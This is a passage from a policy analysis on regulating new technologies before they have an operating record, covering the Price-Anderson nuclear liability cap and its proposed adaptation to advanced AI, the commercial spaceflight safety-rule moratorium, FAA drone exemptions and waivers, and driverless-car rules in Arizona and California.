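Nine months after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuees, some of whom later returned the unspent money, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

The rest took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in total. Arceneaux and colleagues divide this into $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses, so about 40% did not go to claimants.

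This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can pay people quickly in an emergency, but it is not evidence about the cap, because the total paid was about half of the private insurance then available and an eighth of the legal limit. Congress could have required the insurance and removed the need to prove fault without limiting liability, although insurers and suppliers might have resisted.

An accident that tested the cap would look more like the one at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Arceneaux and colleagues put its damages at more than $200 billion, about 12 times the current American limit, though some of those costs would probably fall outside the Act. They consider such an accident unlikely in the United States. In the most severe accidents that American plant owners have modeled, off-site costs range from $6 billion to $57 billion, depending on the plant. Japan did not cap its operators'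 liability, and the government still had to finance the compensation, so removing a cap does not guarantee that a company can pay what it owes.

### What the cap is worth

The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that critics call the Act an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Act, says it has cost taxpayers very little. Both may be right, since the cap costs nobody anything until an accident's damages exceed it, but it saves companies the price of insurance above the limit.

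Published estimates of the cap's value differ widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap was worth $60 million a year per reactor before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that calculation in 1998 and reduced the post-1988 figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

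The answers vary so much because they depend on the assumed probability and size of a very large accident. The expected annual value of the cap is the damage above the limit multiplied by the annual probability of an accident that large. The worst case in the American plant studies is $56.8 billion, which exceeds the current limit by about $40 billion. If the probability of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the cap is worth about $400,000 a year to each reactor. At 1 in a million, it is worth $40,000. With damage of $200 billion and a probability of 1 in 100,000, it is worth $1.8 million. The operating record cannot yet show which of these probabilities is right, and the range in WASH-740 was even wider.

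Analysts also disagree about what to measure. An insurer would charge more than the expected loss for a risk it could not estimate, which makes the subsidy larger. But bankruptcy would limit what a utility paid even without the Act, so part of the benefit would exist anyway.

### Did the industry need it, and did safety suffer?

The best evidence that the cap made the industry possible is the sworn testimony that companies gave repeatedly from 1956 onward. But they had an interest in saying so, and Consolidated Edison's willingness to proceed suggests that the largest utilities might have built a few reactors without the cap. The claim is more convincing for suppliers, because a company that made valves or pumps for a reactor could have faced a ruinous lawsuit over a small contract. Investors still worry about liability. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal*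 (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, a Japanese-financed project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama had stalled because lenders feared having to pay for an accident. American officials had assured them verbally, but not in writing, that they would not have to.

The effect on safety is harder to establish. In theory, a company that pays only part of the damage will spend too little on preventing it. But a utility with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than $2 billion, so raising its liability from $16 billion to $200 billion would hardly change its behavior. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents most for large companies that could pay more, and for suppliers, whom the Act shields almost completely.

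Owners still have other incentives to prevent accidents. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost $973 million, about 23 times the $42 million that insurers paid in claims, although the NRC has since required owners to insure against that cost too. Retrospective premiums also give each owner a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers make a considerable effort to price the risk at each site, but notes that their policy limits protect them from truly catastrophic losses.

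With liability capped, licensing is the main protection against the worst accidents, as the Supreme Court said. Relying on licensing is reasonable as long as the regulator is competent and independent. Three Mile Island had a license, and the NRC tightened its rules after the accident there, so the license had clearly not dealt with every important hazard. Nobody has shown that the cap contributed to the accident, and with only one major accident in the American record, it would be very difficult to show whether it did.

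### Price-Anderson as a model for AI

Several writers have proposed adapting the nuclear system to the most capable AI models. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues that developers should be liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and should have to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, just as only a reactor's operator effectively is. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules. For losses that no private insurer could cover, Trout has separately proposed that the government charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk that developer creates. The fee would address a weakness of the 1957 Act, under which the government took on most of the risk without being able to price it.

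*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, while acknowledging that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. That difference matters for insurance. Instruments can detect a release of radiation at a known site, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and claimants may disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how much cover incidents of different severity need.

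In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed nearly the opposite of a cap. He argued that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money, instead of after a disaster that bankrupted it. Its liability would sometimes exceed the actual damage. Price-Anderson restricts punitive damages, although courts disagree about how far.

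The choice between these approaches has become more pressing because the Trump administration has turned to legal liability to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Two features of the nuclear system would be hard to copy. Retrospective premiums work because dozens of similar reactors share the cost, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Some of those companies are also far richer than any utility, so a cap would protect money that victims could otherwise collect.

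The other feature is that a nuclear operator is covered by the cap only after a federal regulator has licensed its plant. The Supreme Court relied on that review when it rejected the argument about safety. American AI developers need no comparable license to release a model, so an AI liability cap without licensing would lack the safeguard that the Court thought made the nuclear cap acceptable. Trout does not offer insurance as a substitute for regulation.

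## The ban on passenger safety rules in commercial spaceflight

In commercial spaceflight, Congress restricted the safety regulator, which it had not done when it capped what victims of a nuclear accident could collect. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 gave the Department of Transportation power to protect people on board private spacecraft but barred it from using most of that power for eight years. When Congress passed the Act, American companies had made five crewed spaceflights, all in SpaceShipOne and each with one person on board. Congress has since extended the ban seven times, and it now ends on January 1, 2028.

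### Consent in place of rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches and reentries, and writes rules to protect the public. Those rules cover the crew's training and medical fitness, because a pilot who loses control could endanger people on the ground. The FAA also checks that a spacecraft works as intended, but it does not certify the craft as safe for passengers.

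During the ban, which the statute calls a "learning period", the FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice only if, during a flight, it has caused a death or serious injury or contributed to an event that carried a high risk of one. The FAA cannot impose a restriction based only on a flaw that engineers find in a ground test or computer model. When it issues a rule, it must describe the event that led to it.

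Without federal passenger safety rules, commercial spaceflight relies on informed consent. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) and the statute behind it require the operator to tell passengers in writing about the risks and the safety record, and to warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle. Passengers can ask questions before they sign. They also sign a waiver of claims against the operator, its contractors and the government, under a provision that lasts until September 2028. Thierer's case for granting permission in advance depends on people being able to sue afterward, but space passengers give up much of that remedy.

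Consent is a better substitute for safety rules for space passengers than for a nuclear reactor's neighbors, who never agreed to the risk. Space passengers are few, mostly rich, and flying for adventure. In 2017 the FAA told Congress that the public would expect more safety as people began flying for work and then for transportation, and that the government would probably have to regulate by that last stage.

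### Seven extensions

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) gives most of the dates below, and a 2024 brief from the same agency adds the extension to January 2025.

| Year | New end date | Circumstances or argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | October 1, 2015 | No passenger had yet flown on an American company's spacecraft |
| 2015 | October 1, 2023 | Early rules might restrict designs, and companies needed time to develop standards |
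| 2023 | January 1, 2024 | Part of a stopgap spending law |
| 2023 | March 9, 2024 | Part of a stopgap aviation law |
| 2024 | May 11, 2024 | Part of another stopgap aviation law |
| 2024 | January 1, 2025 | Companies were asking for more time, and the FAA said it was ready to begin |
| 2024 | January 1, 2028 | The same dispute continued |

The industry kept arguing that it had too little experience, even as flights became more frequent. Companies made 15 crewed flights from 2004 through 2020, then 27 between January 2021 and June 2024. In 2023 the Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC), through which the industry advised the FAA, said missions were still infrequent and there were few operators. It thought the industry would be ready for regulation only when flights were "routine and the flight rates substantial, which could take decades".

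Nobody has said how many flights would be enough to lift the ban. In 2015 Congress told the FAA to propose measures of the industry's readiness for safety rules. Two years later the FAA produced a list that included the number of operators, signs of unsafe operation and progress on voluntary standards. It set no targets, saying it wanted to leave Congress "maximum flexibility".

An FAA committee drawn largely from industry reported in April 2025 that it saw no urgent need for a new safety framework. The FAA abolished the Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC) the same year. The ban's end date had not changed as of November 17, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

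Rules would not follow immediately even if Congress let the ban lapse. The FAA's 2023 timetable allowed about three and a half years between receiving that committee's advice and publishing a final rule. If the FAA takes that long after the ban ends in January 2028, passengers will fly without federal safety rules until 2031, 27 years after the Act.

### SpaceShipTwo and the missing analysis

One accident has met the conditions for an early rule. SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic, broke apart over California during a test flight on October 31, 2014. The copilot died, and the pilot was seriously injured.

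The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* explains how the accident happened. SpaceShipTwo had a "feather", a tail section that pivoted upward to slow and steady the craft as it reentered the atmosphere. Locks held the feather down during the climb. The copilot was supposed to release them at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but did so just after 0.8. As the craft approached the speed of sound, the forces on the tail overcame the actuators, which engineers had not designed to hold it alone at that speed. The feather opened without a command, and the craft broke apart about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft had released it.

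The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to consider that a single human error could destroy the vehicle. The copilot had been working under time pressure, with vibration and loads he had not recently experienced. SpaceNews also reported a finding that Scaled had not made sure its test pilots understood the danger of unlocking early.

FAA rules already required Scaled to analyze hazards from human and software error. Scaled had not listed such errors as causes of hazards, reasoning that its training, procedures and backup systems would prevent the hazards. The FAA noticed the omission when Scaled applied to renew its test permit, and in July 2013 it waived the requirement. In its Federal Register notice (2013), the FAA cited Scaled's simulator training, gradual test program, chase planes and second pilot, who could correct the first one's mistakes. It also acknowledged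 that the simulator could not reproduce all the motion of a real flight.

The FAA also relied on the remote location, since only about three people per square mile lived beneath the rocket-powered part of the flight. To grant a waiver, the FAA had to find that it was in the public interest and would not jeopardize public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The FAA was right about public safety, since the debris fell across five miles of desert and hurt nobody on the ground. But it had excused Scaled from studying the type of error that killed the copilot. A full analysis might still have missed early unlocking, but Scaled would have had to look for such errors. The NTSB's list of safety issues included "missed opportunities" in the FAA's handling of hazard analyses and waivers.

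The accident is weaker evidence against the ban than it first appears, because the ban had not stopped the FAA from requiring the analysis. The FAA had a rule that required it and waived that rule. After the accident, the FAA was free to write a rule for the safety of people on board, but it did not, and the NTSB had not recommended one. The FAA did revise its inspection and waiver procedures. Under its *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* (2018), a company must identify the exact sections it wants waived and explain why the waiver would not endanger the public. The list of what the company must show still does not mention the crew or passengers separately.

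### What 51 flights can show

American companies had made 51 crewed flights under FAA licenses or permits by May 2025. The first 30, through October 2022, carried 92 people. As of November 2026, no passenger or government astronaut had died on a commercial mission.

This is a small operating record. Thirty-six of the flights were suborbital, meaning that they reached space briefly without circling the Earth. The SpaceShipTwo accident was the only catastrophic failure among them, a rate of 2.8%, but the true rate could be as high as one in eight at 95% confidence. The other 15 flights had no catastrophic failures, which by the failure-free formula rules out only rates worse than about one in five. These limits are optimistic because they combine vehicles with very different designs.

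NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to design for a risk of losing the crew no greater than 1 in 270. Confirming that rate from flight records alone would take about 810 flights without a loss. Congress's audit agency, GAO, counted 12 commercial space operations with people on board in 2023, and at that pace 810 flights would take nearly 70 years. NASA uses engineering estimates of risk instead, and a short flight history would not prevent the FAA from doing the same.

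The thin record also weakens informed consent. Operators must give passengers the combined safety record of government and private vehicles. The FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2024) puts that record at 1,266 people, 400 flights and five catastrophic failures. Those totals can convince passengers that spaceflight is dangerous, but they give little information about the spacecraft those passengers will board.

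The FAA's record on protecting the public is much stronger. GAO found that 50 of 433 commercial launches between 2000 and January 2023 ended in explosions or other mishaps, and none killed or seriously injured a member of the public. The FAA regulated public safety throughout, and commercial operations without people on board still grew from 32 in 2018 to 112 in 2023. However, rules for passengers would probably interfere more with vehicle design.

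### RAND's assessment and the industry's reply

In 2015 Congress also ordered an independent study of whether the industry was ready for regulation. Ligor, Miller and colleagues carried it out at RAND with FAA funding and published it as *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023). They reviewed documents and interviewed officials, companies and the organizations that write technical standards.

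They recommended letting the ban expire, continuing to develop voluntary standards, setting up a committee to advise on rules, and giving the FAA more money and staff. They did not propose particular rules or a date for them. Several interviewees thought that data reporting and basic requirements for fire suppression, emergency exits and restraints would be reasonable places to start. Detailed rules on vehicle design seemed premature to them because the vehicles differed so much and were still changing.

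The FAA agreed that it was time to begin, but the companies did not. COMSTAC's members included every American operator of crewed flights, and those operators unanimously called the learning period "crucial" to a robust and safe industry. William Gerstenmaier, a senior SpaceX executive, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2023 that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage and delay technology that would make flights safer. He added that the FAA was already overwhelmed by its licensing work. RAND's interviewees were also concerned about staffing, so the study tied the end of the ban to more resources.

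Companies also worried that regulation would force them to reveal trade secrets, but RAND found no quantifiable evidence for this. Gerstenmaier's warning about freezing designs is stronger, since a rule written around one capsule might make little sense for a winged craft. The FAA's answer is to specify the level of safety and let each company choose how to reach it. NASA imposed demanding standards on SpaceX for its astronaut flights, and SpaceX still developed a spacecraft that now carries tourists too. That case shows that a new design can meet strict requirements, though it doesn't prove that a smaller company could afford to meet them.

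### How much the learning period taught

Companies have learned from their own flights, but outsiders have learned much less because the law did not require companies to pool their safety data. Ligor and colleagues could not assess each company's practices because the companies treated the information as proprietary. Government officials told the researchers that they knew little about how companies tracked incidents internally. Some lessons did pass between companies in conversation or when employees changed jobs.

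Commercial aviation has a confidential system for sharing safety reports, and a law protects those reports from disclosure. Spaceflight has no equivalent law. Only three companies fly people, so it would also be hard to hide which one had supplied a report. The NTSB identified an incomplete database of mishaps as a problem after the 2014 accident, so the gap was known for most of the period.

Voluntary standards have come slowly. Ligor and colleagues counted 20 relevant published standards by December 2022, on subjects such as life support, propellant handling and staff training, and six more being written or revised. The industry had not adopted a common set of them for passenger safety, and nobody outside the companies could check which ones they followed. The FAA has published recommended practices since 2014, but companies don't have to follow them.

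The industry committee that reported in 2025 thought this pace matched the industry's small size. The FAA suspected that the lack of regulation was partly responsible, because companies had no official safety requirements to write standards for. Ligor and colleagues suggested that firms that wanted to avoid rules also had a reason not to agree on standards, because the FAA might take agreement as a sign that the industry was ready for regulation. But a fatal accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation, which gave firms a reason to cooperate. RAND did not find that the ban had helped produce standards, useful measures of readiness or preparation for regulation.

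Congress could have made each extension conditional on companies sharing incident data or adopting standards. The 2015 extension required the RAND study and progress reports from the FAA, but the extension to 2028 added no reporting requirements.

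## Commercial drones and the exemptions that came before the rules

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so in 2012 a company that wanted to photograph houses with a small drone faced rules that the FAA had written for planes with people on board. For example, it needed an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an aircraft is safe to fly. In *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), the FAA acknowledges that many of these rules do not suit drones and that drone operators cannot comply with some of them.

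Congress had barred most passenger safety rules in commercial spaceflight, but it ordered the FAA to write rules for drones by September 30, 2015. Until those rules were ready, the FAA could exempt individual operators.

### How a Section 333 petition worked

Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 allowed the government to decide that a particular drone could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate. *Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016), a Bard College study, describes how the FAA used this power. A petitioner told the FAA which drones it would fly, for what purpose, and how the public would benefit. It also had to identify the rules it wanted lifted and explain why lifting them would not reduce safety. If the FAA agreed, it sent a letter listing the permitted work and the conditions. The operator typically had to fly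 low, by day and within sight, away from airports and bystanders, and the pilot needed a license.

The FAA issued the first six exemptions on September 25, 2014, to film and television companies, five in California and one in Texas. Early petitions took as long as 215 days. In spring 2015 the agency began using contractors to compare each petition with a checklist, and it quickly approved those that closely resembled earlier ones. It granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May. It had also stopped requiring a separate authorization before each flight, as long as the drone stayed low and away from airports.

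By August 2016 the FAA had granted more than 5,500 exemptions. Most applied much the same conditions to much the same kind of flying, so the FAA was in effect applying a general rule through individual exemptions.

Gettinger and Holland Michel sorted the 2,732 exemptions granted through December 2015 by purpose. About three-quarters listed photography and film, real estate, or both. Agriculture appeared in only 595 (22%), although a drone trade association had forecast in 2013 that farming would bring the largest economic benefits. Emergency services grew fastest, from 3% of exemptions in the first eight months to 19% in the last three. Almost a third of the holders were in California, Florida and Texas. Two-thirds of the listed drones came from one manufacturer, DJI.

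These figures show planned uses, which may differ from actual ones. Petitioners often copied their lists of uses from earlier petitions with few changes. About one exemption in nine listed training, which the FAA did not yet allow exemption holders to offer.

### The inspector general's 2016 audit

The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the program in *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) and found that the FAA had relied entirely on what applicants told it. The FAA did not verify, before or after granting an exemption, that the operator understood the conditions or could meet them, such as having a licensed pilot. One operator who flew a mile from a major airport, despite a five-mile limit, told the FAA that he had not read and understood his exemption, and received a warning letter.

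The FAA often did not know where the drones were flying because it recorded only the mailing address on the petition, which might belong to the applicant's lawyer. One operator flew in 12 places across six states in a single month. Local inspectors received no notice of most flights in their area, and the FAA had not made planned inspections a priority because it considered small drones low risk. As of April 2016, the only drone training available to inspectors was two outdated online courses.

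Exemption holders had to file monthly reports on where they flew, which aircraft they used and any incidents. The reports went to the FAA's air traffic branch, which did not routinely analyze them or pass them to the safety inspectors. For four months, one operator's reports indicated that it was flying at night, in breach of its exemption. Nobody acted until an inspector investigating a complaint asked for the reports.

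Penalties were rare. By April 2016 the FAA had opened 30 enforcement cases against drone operators, with or without exemptions. It had closed 18 of them and collected $22,805, or about $1,270 per closed case. In one of the open cases it was seeking $1.9 million for 47 unauthorized flights over crowded cities. Over the same period it sent operators at least 625 educational letters. This was a deliberate policy, and probably a sensible one for people who had never dealt with an aviation regulator. The FAA also could not always identify the operator of a reported drone.

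The FAA accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations but argued that it had already carried out four. It has since become less lenient. In April 2026 it announced a program to speed up and increase enforcement against people who break the rules for small drones, according to the Federal Register.

### Part 107 and the evidence behind it

The FAA published its general rule for small drones, Part 107, in June 2016, about nine months after Congress's deadline. Anyone who passes an aeronautical knowledge test can now fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for work without asking for an exemption. The drone must stay within the operator's sight and give way to all other aircraft. FAA officials described the rule as generally more permissive than the exemptions and expected most exemption holders to switch to it. The FAA later expanded the rule to allow routine flights at night and over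 people under certain conditions.

The exemptions could not have contributed much to the rule's original design, because the FAA proposed the rule in February 2015, when it had granted fewer than 50 exemptions by Gettinger and Holland Michel's count. Thousands more operators were flying by the time the FAA finalized the rule, but the auditors found that nobody was routinely analyzing the operators' reports.

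The main argument for Part 107 was that its limits would keep any accident small, because a light drone that stays low and in view of its operator can hurt only a limited number of people. This argument is reasonable for most camera drones and does not need an operating record, but it did not cover every hazard. The auditors pointed out that the FAA did not yet know what would happen if a jet engine sucked in a small drone, and that it was still studying collisions with airliners.

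Even so, as Congress intended, the exemptions let an industry start work while the FAA wrote a rule. That rule replaced most of the exemptions less than two years after the FAA granted the first one.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

A drone that has to stay within its operator's sight is of little use for delivering packages across a suburb or inspecting a long pipeline. Part 107 allows the FAA to waive the line-of-sight rule for an operator who can show that the flight will be safe. Commercial operators have depended on these waivers and other individual approvals since Part 107 took effect.

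The main technical problem is avoiding other aircraft. Most operators with waivers use a receiver that picks up the position signals many crewed aircraft broadcast, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). But gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters may not broadcast, and they often fly below 500 feet, where drones fly too. Drones can also carry cameras or microphones to detect these aircraft, but aircraft and birds can be hard to tell apart on camera, and microphones also pick up wind and traffic noise. Ground radar works at night but covers only a limited area.

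The number of permissions the FAA has granted is hard to establish. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports the inspector general's figure of 190 waivers by October 2024. GAO counted more than 1,000 by December 2025. The inspector general also reported that "approvals" rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, but that total covers several kinds of permission and evidently uses a different unit. The FAA may have sped up considerably after 2024, but these numbers cannot show by how much.

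To carry other people's goods for pay beyond the operator's sight, a delivery company also needs an air carrier certificate under rules designed for charter airlines, and exemptions from the parts that make no sense for a drone. Gayed (2026), in *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*, an investment newsletter, counts only seven certified delivery operators since 2019. The FAA has cut the average processing time from two and a half years to between six and eight months.

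The FAA also ran programs to gather evidence for a general rule. The first, the Integration Pilot Program, lasted from 2017 through 2020, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Its successor, BEYOND, was supposed to help drones move from waivers to established rules. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that participants made 70,563 flights in BEYOND's first phase, which ended in 2024, including 48,383 beyond the operator's sight.

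On nearly all of those longer flights, a second person on the ground still watched the sky. Fewer than 763 flights, or less than 2%, had no such observer. Companies generally regard flying without observers as essential to a profitable service because observers add so much to the cost. Even if there had been 763 unobserved flights, all free of collisions, the failure-free formula would rule out only a collision rate worse than about one in 250 flights. The program also tested few different kinds of operation, since two participants accounted for 95% of the flights beyond sight.

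Even the figure of 763 is doubtful. One operator told the inspector general it had flown without observers, but the FAA's records showed it had used them. The auditors also found discrepancies in the number of flights and operators listed under the wrong program.

### The proposal for Part 108

The FAA began work on a rule for these flights in 2021, and an advisory committee reported in March 2022. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to publish a proposal by September of that year and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal, known as Part 108, on August 7, 2025, almost 11 months late. The proposal drew about 3,100 substantive comments. In July 2026 the FAA sent a final version to the White House for review.

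*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule had not appeared by December 3, 2026, four days before its deadline.

The main dispute is over which aircraft must yield. Part 107 requires a drone to yield to every other aircraft, but the proposal would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a Part 108 drone in some airspace. The exceptions include busy airspace around major airports, aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

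The advisory committee had recommended something similar because a drone can't avoid an aircraft it can't detect. But a pilot may not see a small drone in time to yield to it, and some gliders and balloons have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter. FAA officials told GAO that the committee's version did not account for low-flying aircraft without transmitters or for police and military aircraft that switch theirs off. The FAA's solution is a cheap portable transmitter, but it still has to define the requirements. In 2024 tests of such a device, its position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure all weakened the signal.

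The proposal would therefore shift some of the responsibility for avoiding collisions from the drone company to pilots who gain nothing from the drone's flight. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period to ask about right of way and the transmitters.

### Section 927 waivers

While Part 108 was pending, the FAA set out another way to get relief. Section 927 of the 2024 law lets the agency waive any applicable aviation rule for a drone, even if the rule does not provide for waivers. The table compares the four main routes.

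| Route | Created | What it permits | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 333 exemption | 2012 | Commercial flights without an airworthiness certificate | No adverse effect on safety, and a public benefit |
| Part 107 waiver | 2016 | Departures from some Part 107 limits, such as the line-of-sight rule | That the flight will be safe under the waiver's terms |
| Section 44807 exemption, which replaced Section 333 | 2018 | Flights that do not fit existing rules, such as some crop spraying | No adverse effect on safety or an equal level of it, and a public benefit |
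| Section 927 waiver | 2024 | Departures from any applicable aviation rule | No adverse effect on safety or an equal level of it |

A Section 927 waiver has to meet the same safety test as an exemption, and the FAA says its safety analysis will be identical. But the applicant does not have to show a public benefit, and the FAA does not have to publish the request for comment. To qualify, an operation must meet at least one of four criteria: it has little effect on the public, it is a valuable but limited use such as disaster relief, it involves emerging technology, or the faster process would improve safety, perhaps by giving a crew more time to prepare.

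Applicants should include a flight history where relevant, along with manuals, a training program and a risk analysis. The FAA sets no minimum number of flights, so a company with little operating record can still qualify on engineering evidence.

In November 2026 the FAA used Section 927 to let a Texas company, Skyways, fly a drone from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf of Mexico. *FAA Approves Long-Range Drone Flight to Offshore Oil Platform* (Ryan, 2026) describes a plan to inspect a pipeline route and simulate a delivery. The flight seems a suitable use of the power because it is a single demonstration and much of it is over water.

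The FAA argues that public comments often add little to its decision, especially about tests in closed areas. That is plausible for a test range but less convincing for new commercial uses in shared airspace, where other pilots may know about traffic the applicant has overlooked. Public petitions also help outsiders study what a regulator is doing. Gettinger and Holland Michel built their database from petitions and grant letters the FAA had put online, and a similar study of Section 927 would depend on the FAA choosing to publish the equivalent documents.

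### The safety record

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States between 2006 and October 2024. Five were midair collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft, according to GAO. That is a small number for such a large fleet, though the Board's investigations do not cover every accident.

Drones have caused serious damage in flights that involved no exemption. In January 2025 a hobbyist lost sight of a drone near a wildfire in Los Angeles, and it tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane. Delivery drones have crashed too, including two of Amazon's that flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025.

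Reports of drones near aircraft are much more common than collisions. The FAA received 238 reports of drone sightings in 2014 and more than 1,100 in 2015. The inspector general analyzed 1,411 reports from November 2014 to January 2016 and found that 71% placed the drone at or above 400 feet, the usual altitude limit for drones. In 21% the drone was reportedly within 500 feet of an aircraft, and in 4% the pilot took evasive action or declared a near miss.

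The FAA had not verified those reports. AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* says sightings are hard to verify because radar often misses small drones and pilots struggle to identify them with certainty. An increase in sightings could mean more dangerous flying, more drones or more pilots looking out for them. Sightings also rarely reveal whether the operator had permission, so they can't show whether exempted companies fly more safely than hobbyists.

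Injuries on the ground were even harder to count during the exemption period, because FAA inspectors logged cases of drones hitting pedestrians in the same database and under the same label as training sessions and meetings they had attended.

Most of this record doesn't show how much drones fly. The FAA forecast more than a million commercial drones and 1.87 million recreational ones by the end of 2025, but a drone may fly every day or not at all. At least one large count of flights does exist. Gayed reports that, according to FAA officials in November 2026, commercial drones had made 2.2 million flights using traffic management services, which help operators keep their drones apart. If none of those flights had hit a crewed aircraft, the true collision rate would probably be lower than about one in 730,000 flights. To calculate an actual accident rate, the FAA would also need a record of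 every crash and near miss on those flights.

### What the FAA learned from the exemptions

The Department of Transportation and its inspector general disagree about how useful the test programs were. The department says BEYOND produced critical safety data that informed Part 108. The inspector general found in 2025 that the FAA was collecting data but not using comprehensive data to inform its rules. The FAA's rule writers had also decided they no longer needed information on social and economic benefits, although collecting it was one of the program's goals.

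Both accounts may be partly right. Flights in North Texas, where several companies have shared the same airspace since 2024, did influence the proposal. The FAA concluded from them that companies could run much of a drone traffic system themselves if they followed a common technical standard. This lesson about organizing drone traffic is useful and would have been hard to learn without letting the companies fly, but the flights provide much less evidence about how often a drone will fail to detect a glider.

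The FAA had plenty of reporting requirements, but it has been weak at combining and checking the results. It has made monthly flight reports a condition of its approvals for complex flights beyond the operator's sight, much as it did for Section 333 exemptions. In 2016 the FAA promised to connect its separate drone databases by March 2018, but in 2025 the inspector general found that the agency still did not consolidate data across its offices.

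The FAA has long used individual waivers as a substitute for a rule on flights beyond the operator's sight, though it could have written one at any time. It had good reasons for caution, since a waiver, unlike a national rule, can be tailored to one route, and the problem of aircraft that don't broadcast their position remains unsolved. But a decade of waivers has favored companies that can afford repeated applications and left the FAA with scattered evidence on the question that matters most for the rule. After the 2025 audit, the FAA planned to have a single searchable database of flight data by May 31, 2026, almost ten months after it published the Part 108 proposal.

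## Driverless cars on state roads in Arizona and California

Driverless-car companies need the cooperation of both federal and state governments, whereas drone companies deal mainly with one national regulator. Federal rules cover a car's design and equipment, while the states license drivers and decide who may use the roads. Early test vehicles were mostly ordinary cars with added sensors and software, so the states largely decided how soon the public would share the road with them.

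Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011. Arizona's governor later invited companies to test with few conditions, while California required them to get a series of permits. Both states were deciding how much to require before the technology had an operating record. Neither was lifting a safety standard for automated driving, because none existed.

### Arizona's invitation and California's permits

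Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order in August 2015 directing Arizona's agencies to support testing on public roads. A licensed driver working for the company had to monitor the car but could do so from outside it, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The order also created an oversight committee. Almost a year later, the Arizona Department of Transportation announced the committee's first meeting in *Self-Driving Vehicles Oversight Committee to hold its first meeting* (2016).

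In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in San Francisco because Uber had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) welcomed the company and advertised "no special permits or licensing required".

Ducey's second order, issued on March 1, 2018, set terms for cars with nobody inside. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on a fatal crash later that month, describes those terms. A company had to state in writing that its cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed, and met the usual rules on registration and insurance. The company could send the statement up to 60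 days after testing began, and the state had no process for checking it.

California adopted its first testing rules in 2014 and added rules for cars without a human operator in April 2018. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and public use. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers.

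| Activity | Arizona after March 2018 | California after April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with an operator inside | No conditions beyond ordinary traffic and vehicle law | A permit, trained operators who monitor the car, and earlier testing in controlled conditions |
| Testing with nobody inside | A written statement | A second permit, constant remote monitoring, and extensive earlier testing in conditions like those on the intended roads |
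| Public use with nobody inside | The same written statement | A third DMV permit, plus CPUC permission to carry passengers |
| Reports on test driving | None specific to automated cars | Crashes, and a yearly count of disengagements |

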